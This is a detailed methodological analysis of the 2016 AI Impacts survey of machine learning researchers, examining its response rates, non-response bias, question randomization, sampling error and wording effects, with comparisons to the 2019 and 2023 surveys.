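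The last two columns show why small differences between the rates don't mean much. For 2023, Grace and colleagues left out the 1,607 addresses whose messages bounced or failed. Including them, as the other teams appear to have done, would lower the rate from 15.0% to 13.8%. The 2016 team doesn't say how many of its messages bounced. If 8% did, as in 2023, and the 1,634 people contacted include those whose messages bounced, the 2016 response rate among the rest was about 23.4%.

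Partial answers can make a much bigger difference to the response rate. Of the 524 people who responded in 2019, Zhang and colleagues excluded 214 from their forecasting analysis because they hadn't answered the forecasting questions, and another 14 because their answers were inconsistent or unintelligible. A technical error had removed some questions from part of the sample's surveys, which may explain some of the missing answers. The exclusions left 296 people, so the response rate was either 20% or 11.2% of those contacted, depending on whether the excluded people are counted. In 2023, counting partial answers made little difference, because 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

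It isn't clear who is included in the 352 respondents reported for 2016. Grace and colleagues give that number in the main text of their paper, but they count 406 respondents when comparing the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents. They don't explain the other 54, who might have started the survey but answered too little to count. The 2023 preprint gives 259 answers to the 2016 question on HLMI and 97 to the one on full automation of labor. Each person seems to have received only one of those questions, so at least 356 people would have answered part of the survey, which is also more than 352. If all 406 count as respondents, the response rate rises to 24.8%.

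Even with these adjustments, the fall in the response rate between 2016 and 2023 looks real. But it doesn't show that a chance of $250 works better than a guaranteed $50, because too much else changed between the surveys. The 2023 team wrote to twelve times as many people as the 2016 team, drew them from six venues instead of two, and closed the survey after two weeks instead of eight. AI Impacts doesn't mention any payment in its account of the 2022 survey, which also had a higher response rate than the paid survey of 2023. Taken at face value, that would mean that $50 put people off, but the random trial found the opposite.

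Grace and colleagues cite as a benchmark Michael Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26%. Rates tended to fall as invitation lists grew, and Hamilton's figures imply about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2009 survey of life scientists that had a 15.7% response rate. By these standards, 15% was respectable for the 2023 survey, given its huge size. The 2016 survey had a much shorter list, so size doesn't explain why its 21.5% rate was somewhat below Hamilton's median.

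That median is only a rough benchmark for a survey of scientists, though. Hamilton was writing guidance for industry 13 years before the 2016 survey, and Grace and colleagues point out that specialized groups such as scientists often have lower response rates. Rates in more recent surveys of AI researchers can be far lower. AI Impacts mentions a 2025 survey, similar in size and recruitment to its own 2023 survey, that had a response rate of 4%.

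## Did those who answered differ from those who did not?

Nearly four in five of the researchers the 2016 team contacted did not answer, so their views on AI are unknown. Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents, using information from academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. They measured years in the field from the start of a person's doctorate.

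| | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.283 |
| First degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.284 |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.307 |
| First degree in the Middle East | 7.1% | 6.3% | 0.721 |
| First degree elsewhere | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.000 |
| Region unknown | 8.4% | 12.5% | 0.070 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
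| Men | 91.9% | 84.2% | 0.001 |
| Gender unknown | 2.7% | 5.8% | 0.048 |
| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.011 |
| Mean logarithm of citations | 5.9 | 6.4 | 0.0015 |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |

The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the two groups were alike. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. Six of the twelve rows fall below 0.05, when chance would typically produce one at most. Three differences remain significant after dividing the threshold by twelve, a common precaution when making twelve comparisons: respondents were more often male, had fewer citations (on a log scale) and had spent fewer years in the field than those who did not respond.

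Grace and colleagues call the differences small, which is fair by the usual rule of thumb that 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations for years in the field and 0.23 for the logarithm of citations. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary, measures its size better than a p-value does, because even a trivial gap is statistically significant in a big enough sample.

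A few famous researchers with tens of thousands of citations pull up the mean, so the gap of nearly 1,800 in mean citations exaggerates the difference between typical members of the two groups. Taking logarithms reduces these researchers' influence. If these are natural logarithms, the typical respondent had about 365 citations and the typical non-respondent about 600.

"Small" describes the gender difference less well. If the 399 non-respondents are representative of the rest, about 15% of women answered, compared with 27% of men. This gap could have only a small effect on the overall results because so few women were on the list.

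### 352, 406 or 472 respondents?

The comparison includes 406 respondents, 54 more than the 352 in the paper's main text. One regression by Zhang and colleagues covers 472 people who had completed some part of the 2016 survey. No available source explains why the three numbers differ.

The gaps in the data offer a clue. Grace and colleagues identified the gender of about 395 of their 406 respondents and the region of about 372. Suppose the 472 people were those 406 plus 66 whom nobody had looked up. Then the share with missing data would be:

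gender: (472 − 395) ÷ 472 ≈ 16%

region: (472 − 372) ÷ 472 ≈ 21%

Zhang and colleagues report the same shares of missing data, 16% and 21%. So it seems likely that 472 people answered at least part of the survey and that the team looked up 406 of them. The 352 may be those who answered enough to count, but this is a guess.

If so, at least 54 of the 406 people in the comparison gave few forecasts or none. They might have resembled non-respondents more than the other respondents did, which would hide part of the gap, though probably not much of it. If those 54 had averaged 11.1 years in the field, like the non-respondents, the other 352 would have averaged 8.2 years instead of 8.6.

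### Would a different mix have changed the forecasts?

A difference in background biases a forecast only if people with different backgrounds forecast differently. To test this, Grace and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's 50% chance of HLMI on gender, citations, seniority, region and which wording of the question the person had received. Region predicted the date, but seniority, citations and gender did not.

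The regression uses logarithms, so a coefficient of *c* multiplies the number of years by e^*c*. The table gives the coefficients relative to Asia, along with each group's regional mix excluding people whose region was unknown.

| Region of first degree | Coefficient | Multiplies the years by | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0 | 1.00 | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| Europe | 0.518 | 1.68 | 29.6% | 26.9% |
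| North America | 1.050 | 2.86 | 27.7% | 25.2% |
| Middle East | −0.228 | 0.80 | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Elsewhere | −0.267 | 0.77 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

We can now estimate what the respondents would have forecast if they had had the non-respondents' regional mix. Multiplying each coefficient by the region's share and adding up the results gives:

respondents' mix: 0.422

non-respondents' mix: 0.384

change: 0.384 − 0.422 = −0.038, and e^−0.038 ≈ 0.96

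The typical forecast would come about 4% sooner. AI Impacts reports a median of 40 years for respondents who received the fixed-probabilities wording, so the change would be about a year and a half. The effect on a survey of everyone contacted would be smaller, about 3%, because respondents would make up a fifth of that group.

This calculation assumes that people with an unknown region were spread around the world like everyone else in their group. If they had all studied in Asia, the change would be 5% instead of 4%. It also assumes that each coefficient represents the full difference between Asia and another region. Grace and colleagues don't explain how they "standardized" the inputs, but this reading fits their other results. Their aggregate forecast for North Americans was about 2.5 times as long as the one for Asians, close to the 2.86 in the table.

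The regional shares didn't differ significantly, but with about 400 people in each group, sampling error is large enough that the true share who studied in Asia could easily be ten percentage points higher among non-respondents. A shift of that size would bring the typical forecast forward by about 6%.

Seniority may also have had an effect too small for the regression to detect. Its coefficient was 0.097, with a standard error of 0.131, so the data are compatible with a value as high as about 0.36. If that is the effect of one standard deviation of seniority, the more senior non-respondents would have given dates about 10% later, which would more than cancel out the effect of region. However, a value that high is near the edge of what the data allow.

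So the team had good reason to say it could rule out a large bias from the characteristics it measured, because a change of 4%, or even 10%, is far smaller than the differences between respondents.

### What their backgrounds can't tell us

The calculation also assumes that North Americans who ignored the survey would have given the same forecasts, on average, as those who answered it. Public records can't be used to test this. Two professors could have the same age, country and number of citations, yet one might worry about AI and fill in the survey while the other thinks the subject is silly and deletes the email. If every pair of researchers behaved like this, the survey would be badly biased even though the two groups matched on every row of the team's table.

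By the formula given earlier, the bias in an average or a percentage is the share of people who did not answer times the gap between respondents and non-respondents. The survey received 352 responses from 1,634 people, so that share is 0.785. If the two groups differed by ten percentage points on a question, the survey's result would be off by almost eight points.

Take the question on AI safety research, which the questionnaire defined as research mainly aimed at minimizing the risks of AI. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of respondents wanted society to give it higher priority. Only some respondents received the question, but the team chose them at random, so suppose that they speak for all 352. Without any assumption about the people who did not answer, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere between these limits:

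if no non-respondent agreed: 0.215 × 48% ≈ 10%

if every non-respondent agreed: 10% + 78.5% ≈ 89%

More than half of the group's answers are missing, so a true median, such as the median date of HLMI, could be almost anything.

Nobody seriously believes either extreme. A more realistic approach is to ask how much keener to respond the supporters of safety research would have to have been for the result to be misleading. If they were *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share among all those contacted would be:

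0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.52*k*)

| Supporters' likelihood of answering, compared with everyone else's | True share wanting higher priority |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 65% |
| Equally likely | 48% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 38% |
| Twice as likely | 32% |
| Three times as likely | 24% |

Men were about 1.75 times as likely to answer as women, the largest difference in the team's data. If opinions about AI safety affected response rates as much, the true figure could be about a third of researchers instead of half.

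People who reply in the last week of an eight-week survey resemble, in some ways, people who never reply. If the answers changed over the course of the survey, the opinions of those who never replied might therefore have differed from the opinions of those who did. The 2016 paper doesn't report a comparison of early and late answers.

### Who declined the later surveys?

The teams behind the 2019 and 2023 surveys ran similar checks. For 2019, Zhang and colleagues compared their 524 new respondents with 446 randomly chosen non-respondents. They found the same tilt toward junior researchers as in 2016. A third of respondents were still working on a doctorate, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. Respondents' average h-index was 14.4, against 19.7 for non-respondents. (A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers that have each been cited at least 14 times.)

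Respondents in 2019 were also more likely than non-respondents to work in academia (80% compared with 68%). When Zhang and colleagues considered all the characteristics together, only the h-index and working in academia were still clearly linked to responding. They concluded that the level of response bias was not worrying.

For 2023, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted. The table shows similar figures for three other groups. Its figures for 2016 and 2019 are rough estimates from the published shares.

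| Group | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | about 60% | about 90% | 66% |
| People who studied in Asia | about 90% | about 90% | 84% |
| People working in industry | not compared | about 98% | 61% |

People who studied in Asia were a little less likely to answer each time. When Zhang and colleagues wrote again to the people who had answered in 2016, 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Most of these four gaps are weak evidence on their own, and the last was no longer significant after adjusting for other characteristics, but all are in the same direction.

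This matters because people who studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner in all three surveys. In 2023 they also gave a higher median chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, 10% instead of 5%. In its FAQ, AI Impacts concludes that a survey without this bias would have found AI to be "sooner and more risky." The dates in the 2016 survey would probably also have been earlier without it, though only slightly, judging by the calculation above.

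The "not compared" entry in the table marks a gap in the 2016 check, because the team recorded where respondents worked but didn't publish the same information for non-respondents. By 2023, working in industry was the characteristic most strongly linked to not answering. We don't know whether that was already true in 2016, and the 2019 figures are ambiguous. Academics were clearly more likely to answer in 2019, but industry's share was almost the same among respondents and non-respondents, presumably because some people worked in both academia and industry.

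Even a big shortage of industry researchers among respondents might not have changed the HLMI forecasts much. In one of Zhang and colleagues' regressions for 2019, academics gave dates about 19% later than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the share of academics in 2016 was 12 percentage points higher among respondents than non-respondents, as it was in 2019, an effect of that size would have made respondents' typical forecast only about 2% later than non-respondents'.

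The 2023 team also checked whether people had avoided particular questions. On average, 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it, and the rate was never below 90%. AI Impacts then found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the full group. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey because they feel strongly about it, so this is better evidence than any comparison of backgrounds. The 2016 paper has no such breakdown, although the team had asked how much thought people had given to the timing of HLMI.

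### The argument over a 15% response rate

After the results of the 2023 survey came out in January 2024, readers argued about whether its 15% response rate made them worthless. Much of the argument took place in the comments on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024). The main critic, a commenter called lilly, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey and would have answered it differently. Lilly added that non-response becomes a concern when the response rate is below about 70%, and that leading medical journals ask for at least 60%.

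The 2016 survey would also fail these tests, even if all 472 people counted as respondents, which would make the response rate 29%. But a low response rate doesn't necessarily mean a large bias, as the clover example showed, so it is more useful to ask how large the bias is likely to be.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered whether those who answered the 2023 survey differed from those who did not. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. Christiano calculated that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to answer, the true figure would be about 20%. He found so strong an effect implausible, because the invitation had described the survey as about progress in AI and the largest demographic effects were a factor of around 1.5. With an effect of that size, the true figure would be 30% if worried researchers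 were more likely to answer, or 50% if they were less likely.

This approach is sensible, and the table for the 2016 question on safety research uses it too. But Christiano's figure of 1.5 is a guess based on demographic groups. A survey about the future of AI could attract people with strong opinions about AI much more than it attracts junior researchers, for example. Those opinions can only affect who responds if people know what the survey is about, though, and both teams kept their invitations vague. I would be surprised by a threefold effect in either survey, but not by one somewhat larger than 1.5.

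Christiano also pointed out that non-response distorts comparisons less than it distorts absolute levels. If worried researchers are overrepresented, the survey may make the field look more worried than it is, but it can still show which tasks researchers expect machines to master first, or whether opinion has shifted since the last survey. This also applies to the 2016 survey, as long as the same kinds of people respond each time and the bias affects the things being compared about equally.

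Another commenter, Joshua Blake, thought the survey was about as good as a survey of AI researchers could reasonably be, but wanted the team to reweight the answers to correct for who had responded. He expected this to change the results only slightly. The regional calculation above is a simple version of this reweighting for 2016, and it produced a small change.

Some researchers did decline because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and refused to take part. He objected that many of them took the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered but regretted it,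 complaining that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, generally doesn't respond to strangers who email asking for more work. Mitchell suspected that surveys like this one mostly get answers from junior people, who receive less email, and from people eager to be heard.

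It is hard to know how common Dietterich's reason is. For the 2024 survey, the team gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them mentioned objections to the consequences of such research. AI Impacts suggests from this that opinions might explain something like 10% of non-response, but doubts that the figure is that high.

Suppose these objectors made up 10% of non-respondents in 2016, that none of them wanted more safety research, and that the other non-respondents thought like the respondents. The objectors would then be 7.8% of everyone contacted, and the share wanting more safety research would fall from 48% to about 44%. Enthusiasts could have had a similar effect. In 2016, 8% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them wanted more safety research and none would have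 answered an unbiased survey, removing them would only lower the share from 48% to about 43%.

Not all of the criticism applies to 2016. Lilly worried that people who knew the earlier surveys would be more likely to respond, but the 2016 survey was the first in the series, and AI Impacts was almost unknown. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5% in both years, which suggests that the survey's later fame did not produce that number. Van Erven's complaint also applies less, because the separate questions about extinction were added later.

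Dietterich's objection applies, since respondents were told to assume in several of the 2016 questions that HLMI would exist. Mitchell's suspicion about junior people fits the 2016 data well because, on average, respondents had spent two and a half fewer years in the field than non-respondents.

Lilly also suggested contacting perhaps 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and paying them more, say $100 each. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. Lilly doubted this and asked whether the difference was statistically significant, but the discussion contains no figures. In a comment on another forum post, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace said that most people invited to the 2022 survey were also offered payment, usually $50, and doubted that it made much difference. The 2023 randomized trial, which is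 better evidence, found that payment helped.

A smaller version of lilly's idea would have suited the 2016 survey, with the extra money going only to people who had already failed to respond. The team could have picked 100 of them at random and offered each a guaranteed $250, for at most $25,000. If 60 had answered, their opinions would have stood in for 60% of the non-respondents. Together with the original respondents, they would have represented about 69% of everyone contacted:

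21.5% + 0.6 × 78.5% ≈ 69%

The worst-case limits on the safety question would then have been about 31 percentage points apart instead of 78, before adding a margin for the small sample. The answers would also have been the first direct evidence of whether people who didn't take the survey disagreed with those who did.

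## Which questions did each respondent receive?

Grace and colleagues gave each respondent a random subset of the questions, so the number of answers varied by question. About 259 people answered the question on HLMI, but only 24 estimated when a machine would beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II.

The questionnaire printout published by AI Impacts is the best guide to which questions each respondent received, though AI Impacts warns that it contains only part of the randomization logic. The team described some of the missing rules elsewhere, and a reader can infer most of the others from the page labels and the number of answers to each question.

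### The seven steps

Labels from "1 of 7" to "7 of 7" showed respondents their progress through the survey. Three different question blocks have the label "4 of 7", and two have "6 of 7". The team presumably meant each person to receive only one block with each label, because the counter would not have advanced for anyone who received two.

| Step | Subject | What each person received | Evidence |
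|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HLMI, or the automation of occupations | One of the two | Team's account; shares from published counts |
| 2 | Intelligence explosion | Probably two of three questions | Published counts |
| 3 | Long-run impact of HLMI | One question, apparently the same for everyone | Page labels |
| 4 | Inputs to AI progress, progress in one's own area, or disagreements among researchers | Probably one of the three blocks; for inputs, three of five questions | Team's account for "three of five"; labels and counts for the rest |
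| 5 | Milestones | Four of 32 | Team's account |
| 6 | Stuart Russell's argument about AI risk, or AI safety research in general | Probably one of the two | Page labels |
| 7 | Background | Five questions, apparently the same for everyone | Page labels |

Respondents who got the occupations block at step 1 had many more questions to answer than those who got HLMI. They estimated when machines could fully take over four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, and gave a forecast for that job too. They then moved on to full automation of labor. Grace confirmed in 2017 that the survey always asked these questions together.

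Step 2 was about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of progress once machines do most research. One question was about a dramatic speedup in technology after HLMI, and another was about machines vastly better than people at every profession. For the third, respondents read a summary of an argument that an intelligence explosion would happen and estimated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

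The inputs block at step 4 covered how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with, for example, half as many researchers or half as much funding. The disagreements block covered how far respondents' views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical researcher's, and how much public concern about AI came from misunderstandings.

Russell, a computer scientist, argues that a highly capable system could do great harm by pursuing a goal that leaves out something people care about. Respondents who saw this argument at step 6 rated how important the problem was, how valuable it was to work on now and how hard it was. Other respondents instead received a single question on how much priority society should give to AI safety research.

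### One person's route

A hypothetical respondent gets the HLMI question at step 1 and enters the number of years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. (Half of respondents got the fixed-years wording instead.) At step 2, she gives the chance of a technological speedup within two years and within thirty years of HLMI, then rates the argument for an intelligence explosion. She does not get the question about machines that are vastly better than humans at every profession. At step 3, she divides 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

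Step 4 brings Lena the block on her own area. She writes that she has worked in Bayesian statistics for five years. She estimates that in that time the area has covered a tenth of the distance between where it stood when she started and human-level performance. She also thinks progress was faster in the second half of her five years. If an area covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years and continues at the same speed, the rest will take:

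*t* × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f* = 5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 45 years

So Lena has made a second forecast without giving a date. AI Impacts credits this method to the economist Robin Hanson, who found that it gave much later dates than asking people directly. The 2016 team used it as a third way of forecasting something like human-level AI, alongside the questions on HLMI and occupations. It is a clever check, but it assumes steady progress, and Lena has just said that progress isn't steady.

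At step 5 the software happens to pick folding laundry, phone banking, a university mathematics contest and writing a bestseller. Lena enters three numbers for each. At step 6 she answers that society should give AI safety research more priority, and she does not see Russell's argument. She finishes by answering five questions about how much thought she has given to HLMI and to its social effects, whether she is an AI researcher, what she works on and where she works.

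Lena has given 33 answers, counting every number, choice and short written reply as one. She would have given 49 if she had received the occupations block at step 1. The team may have given that block to fewer people because of its length, although they don't say so.

A person who answered every question in a single wording would have given 150 answers, 96 of them about milestones. If Lena took the advertised 12 minutes to give her 33 answers, the full set would have taken her about 55 minutes at the same pace. Few researchers would have finished it, especially those with little interest in the subject. In their preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues confirm that they also used random subsets in 2016 to keep each person's list of questions short.

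This design meant that each question received fewer answers. Cutting the list of milestones from 32 to eight would have given each one about 150 answers instead of 38. But as far as Grace knew, most of the 32 had never been forecast before. Rough estimates for many tasks were probably more useful in a first survey than precise estimates for a few.

### How the team tested the questions

Grace and colleagues developed the questions by interviewing machine learning researchers. They don't report how many they interviewed or what they changed as a result. They also ran pilot studies, and Grace mentions testing questions on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Workers there could show whether a question was confusing, but not whether a specialist would find it precise.

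The team clearly wrote the milestones with specialists in mind, and many came with technical notes. One milestone was beating the best Go players after only as much practice as a human gets. Respondents could read that DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 in his life. Other notes cited recent research papers. The notes help respondents who work in other areas, but they might also influence the forecasts.

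The software also gave each respondent a hidden random number up to 100, which decided who saw certain optional comment boxes. At most steps, about a tenth of people could comment on how they had interpreted the questions, and another tenth could list the considerations behind their answers. If Lena drew 34, she could list her considerations at both step 1 and step 4, because the two pages used overlapping ranges of numbers. The AI Impacts printout shows no such condition for the first comment box after Russell's argument, so everyone who got that block may have seen that box.

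This was a way to look for misreadings without slowing everyone down, but it can't have produced many comments. A tenth of the 352 respondents is about 35 people, and even the main write-in question on misunderstandings of AI got a written reply from only 74 of the 118 people who answered that part. Neither the paper nor AI Impacts' results page includes the comments.

Some questions remained confusing. When Grace and colleagues reused the questions about inputs to progress in 2023, they found far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that people had misunderstood. Taken literally, an answer of 100% to the question on researchers means that there would have been no progress at all with half as many researchers. The 2016 respondents could easily have made the same mistake, since the questions were nearly identical.

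### Working backward from the counts

The inputs block is the easiest to reconstruct, because AI Impacts reports both the rule and the results. Each person who got the block received a random three of its five questions, and the questions drew 71, 64, 71, 68 and 59 answers:

71 + 64 + 71 + 68 + 59 = 333 answers

333 ÷ 3 = 111 people

111 ÷ 352 ≈ 32% of respondents

The 118 people who answered the question on misunderstandings make up another 34%. That leaves 123, or 35%, for the block on a person's own area. So the team almost certainly divided respondents into three equal groups at step 4. If everyone had received the inputs block, each of its questions would have had about 211 answers.

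The split at step 1 was uneven. Before cleaning the data, the 2023 team counted 259 answers on HLMI and 97 on full automation of labor, or 73% and 27%. A planned ratio of three to one would have produced about 267 and 89, and chance could easily explain the difference. A ratio of two to one would have produced about 237 and 119, which is harder to reconcile with the actual numbers.

At step 2, the three questions on an intelligence explosion received 225, 232 and about 214 answers. If all 352 respondents had received two of the three, each question would have had about 235. AI Impacts also calculates correlations between these answers only for people who "received both of a pair", so some people must not have received all three questions. Skipped questions could explain the slight shortfall, and AI Impacts may also have dropped a few answers because the team revised one question early on.

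For the milestones, Grace and colleagues report between 24 and 52 answers each. The counts for 31 of the 32 (all except grouping images of unfamiliar objects) add up to 1,171, an average of 37.8. Adding anything from 24 to 52 for the remaining one gives:

between 1,195 and 1,223 answers in all

1,195 ÷ 4 ≈ 299 people, and 1,223 ÷ 4 ≈ 306 people

The remaining answers are equivalent to full sets from about 300 people. If all 352 respondents had given full sets, each milestone would have 44 answers. Some people probably quit before step 5, some may have skipped a task, and the team may have discarded a few unusable answers.

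Chance can explain nearly all of the variation in the number of respondents per task, which ranged from 24 to 52. Randomly assigning four tasks to each of 300 people would produce counts with a standard deviation of about 5.8, and the actual figure is about 6.4. If many theorists had refused to guess about laundry or LEGO, the counts would probably have been more uneven.

No count is available for step 6 in 2016. In 2023, 1,329 of the 2,778 respondents, or 48%, answered the general question on safety research. If the 2016 team also gave the question to half of the respondents, about 176 people received it.

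### How precise are the answers?

When *n* people answer a yes-or-no question and a proportion *p* say yes, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly divided, at about 98 ÷ √*n* percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

| Answers | Group | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 352 | All respondents | ±5 |
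| 259 | HLMI question | ±6 |
| 118 | Misunderstandings question | ±9 |
| 97 | Full automation of labor | ±10 |
| 37 | A typical milestone | ±16 |
| 24 | StarCraft II | ±20 |

Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research higher priority. With about 176 answers, that figure would have a margin of error of about seven points from chance alone. The true figure could be anywhere from 41% to 55%, so it isn't clear whether supporters were a minority or a majority.

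Most of the forecasts are dates, and their margin of error depends on how spread out the answers are. When the 37 answers for a milestone are ordered from earliest to latest, the median is the 19th, but a different random group could easily have produced a median anywhere between about the 13th and the 25th. That makes little difference if the answers are close together, but if they range from five years to a hundred, the median could move by decades.

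AI Impacts also reports medians separately for the two wordings, so each median is based on about 19 people's answers for a typical milestone and perhaps a dozen for StarCraft II. The effect of such small samples is visible in one median, which put the chance that machines would beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds within 50 years at 99.4995%. That number is exactly halfway between 99% and 99.999%, which were presumably the two middle answers.

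All these margins cover only sampling error, the variation due to which people happened to answer a question. They don't account for confusing questions, poor forecasts or the views of people who ignored the invitation. The software chose at random who received each block, but the 352 respondents were not a random sample of the 1,634 researchers contacted. The smallest margin in the table is therefore the least reliable as a guide to what all those researchers thought.

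### Comparing blocks and correlating answers

Random assignment makes the small groups comparable, so readers can compare results from different blocks as descriptions of the same pool of respondents.

If respondents had chosen their own blocks, those most worried about AI might have picked the safety questions, and roboticists might have picked the questions about laundry and LEGO. The roboticists' forecasts might have been better informed, but a difference between the forecasts for two milestones could then have come from who answered as easily as from the tasks.

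The protection weakens toward the end of the questionnaire, because anyone who quit at step 3 is missing from steps 4 to 7. Earlier questions might also affect later answers. Someone who has just spent several minutes thinking about every occupation being automated could feel differently about the long-run impact of HLMI from someone who has only given three dates. The team could test this by comparing the two groups at step 3, since it assigned them at random, but the paper does not include this comparison.

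The greater loss is in linking one person's answers to each other. To find out whether people who expect an early date for one milestone also expect an early date for another, a researcher needs people who answered both. The chance of receiving any particular pair of milestones was:

(4 ÷ 32) × (3 ÷ 31) ≈ 1.2%

Among 302 people, that comes to three or four. The other figures in this table follow from the same kind of calculation:

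| Pair of questions | People likely to have answered both |
|---|---|
| Date of HLMI and its long-run impact | up to 259 |
| Two questions on an intelligence explosion | about 110 |
| Two questions on inputs to progress | about 33 |
| Date of HLMI and one particular milestone | about 27 |
| Two particular milestones | about 4 |
| Date of HLMI and date of full automation of labor | none |
| Russell's argument and general safety research | none, if each person got one block |

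With 27 people, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.3 about one time in eight. The two wordings make a correlation even less reliable, because half of the 27 would have given years and the other half probabilities. Researchers can convert both into probability curves, but this requires further assumptions.

The empty rows matter most for the survey's strangest result, which is that forecasts for full automation of labor were much later than those for HLMI. Nobody answered both questions, so the survey can't show whether individual researchers would still have given such different dates after seeing both definitions.

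### Was the dataset ever released?

Grace wrote in June 2017 that the team hoped to share the whole dataset soon, "minus a few de-anonymizing bits". The spreadsheet had 344 columns, more than half of them for write-in boxes. Each person received so few of the questions that most of each row must have been blank.

The full dataset does not appear to have been released. AI Impacts' original page on the survey and its later wiki version both provide the list of questions but no dataset. AI Impacts did publish an anonymized dataset for the 2022 survey. The 2023 answers are also public, along with the code used to reanalyze them in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

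The 2016 team also promised to share the file from Qualtrics, the survey software, so that others could repeat the study. The questions are public as a PDF and as the web printout, so others can reuse the wording. But neither seems to fully replace the file, which should contain the rules for assigning blocks.

In 2022 the team gave people who had answered in 2016 the same questions as before, so it must have kept records of what each person had received. That year AI Impacts also published charts of individual 2016 forecasts and of the full spread of opinion on HLMI's long-run impact. These charts are more informative than the medians in the paper, but outsiders can't use them to link one person's answers across blocks.

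The team had promised confidentiality, so it had good reason to be cautious about releasing individual responses. A row that combined a person's research area, years of experience and workplace could identify some respondents even without a name. But the team could remove those columns, as Grace proposed, and it published anonymized answers in 2022.

Because of the missing data, nobody outside the team can explain some small discrepancies in the results. In the 2016 paper, 41% of respondents thought safety research should have about the same priority as it did then, and 12% thought it should have much more. AI Impacts' 2022 page lists 38% and 14% for the same question in 2016. If about 176 people answered, a three-point difference is only about five people. The team may have cleaned the data differently the second time.

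Even with the data, repeating the original analysis might have been difficult. According to Adamczewski, the code for earlier analyses in the series was a collection of notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order.

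## Why were the same questions worded in different ways?

People can give very different answers to questions that mean the same thing, and in 2016 nobody knew which way of asking about human-level AI produced the most accurate dates. AI Impacts explains that the team asked in three ways so that the results would depend less on the peculiarities of any one approach. Most respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) directly, and the rest forecast when particular occupations would be automated and then when all labor would be. About a third of all respondents also answered questions about progress in their own research area, which the team could use to estimate a date for human-level AI.

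The team split the first two groups again. Half of each group received the fixed-probabilities wording and entered numbers of years, while the other half received the fixed-years wording and entered probabilities. That made four versions:

| Question | Wording | Median answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed probabilities | 10% chance in 15 years, 50% in 40, 90% in 100 | about 130 |
| HLMI | Fixed years | 1% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20, 30% within 40 | about 130 |
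| Full automation of labor | Fixed probabilities | 10% chance in 50 years, 50% in 90, 90% in 200 | about 50 |
| Full automation of labor | Fixed years | 0% chance within 10 years, 0.01% within 20, 3% within 50 | about 50 |

(In their 2016 survey paper, Grace and colleagues give 100 years instead of 90 for an even chance of full automation. Neither source explains the difference.)

The number of people who received each version is unpublished, so the last column halves the totals given earlier (259 answers on HLMI and 97 on full automation). An even split is probably about right, because Zhang and colleagues give counts by wording for 20 of the 2016 milestones, and these add up to 351 answers for fixed probabilities and 369 for fixed years.

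### Years or probabilities?

With the fixed-probabilities wording, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years. If the wording made no difference, the median respondent with the other wording would have given the same probability for 40 years, but the actual answer was 30%.

The software randomly assigned each person's wording, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. The regression used to find the regional differences also estimated this effect. Its coefficient for the fixed-probabilities wording was −0.341, and e^−0.341 ≈ 0.71, so people given that wording predicted a 50% chance of HLMI about 29% sooner.

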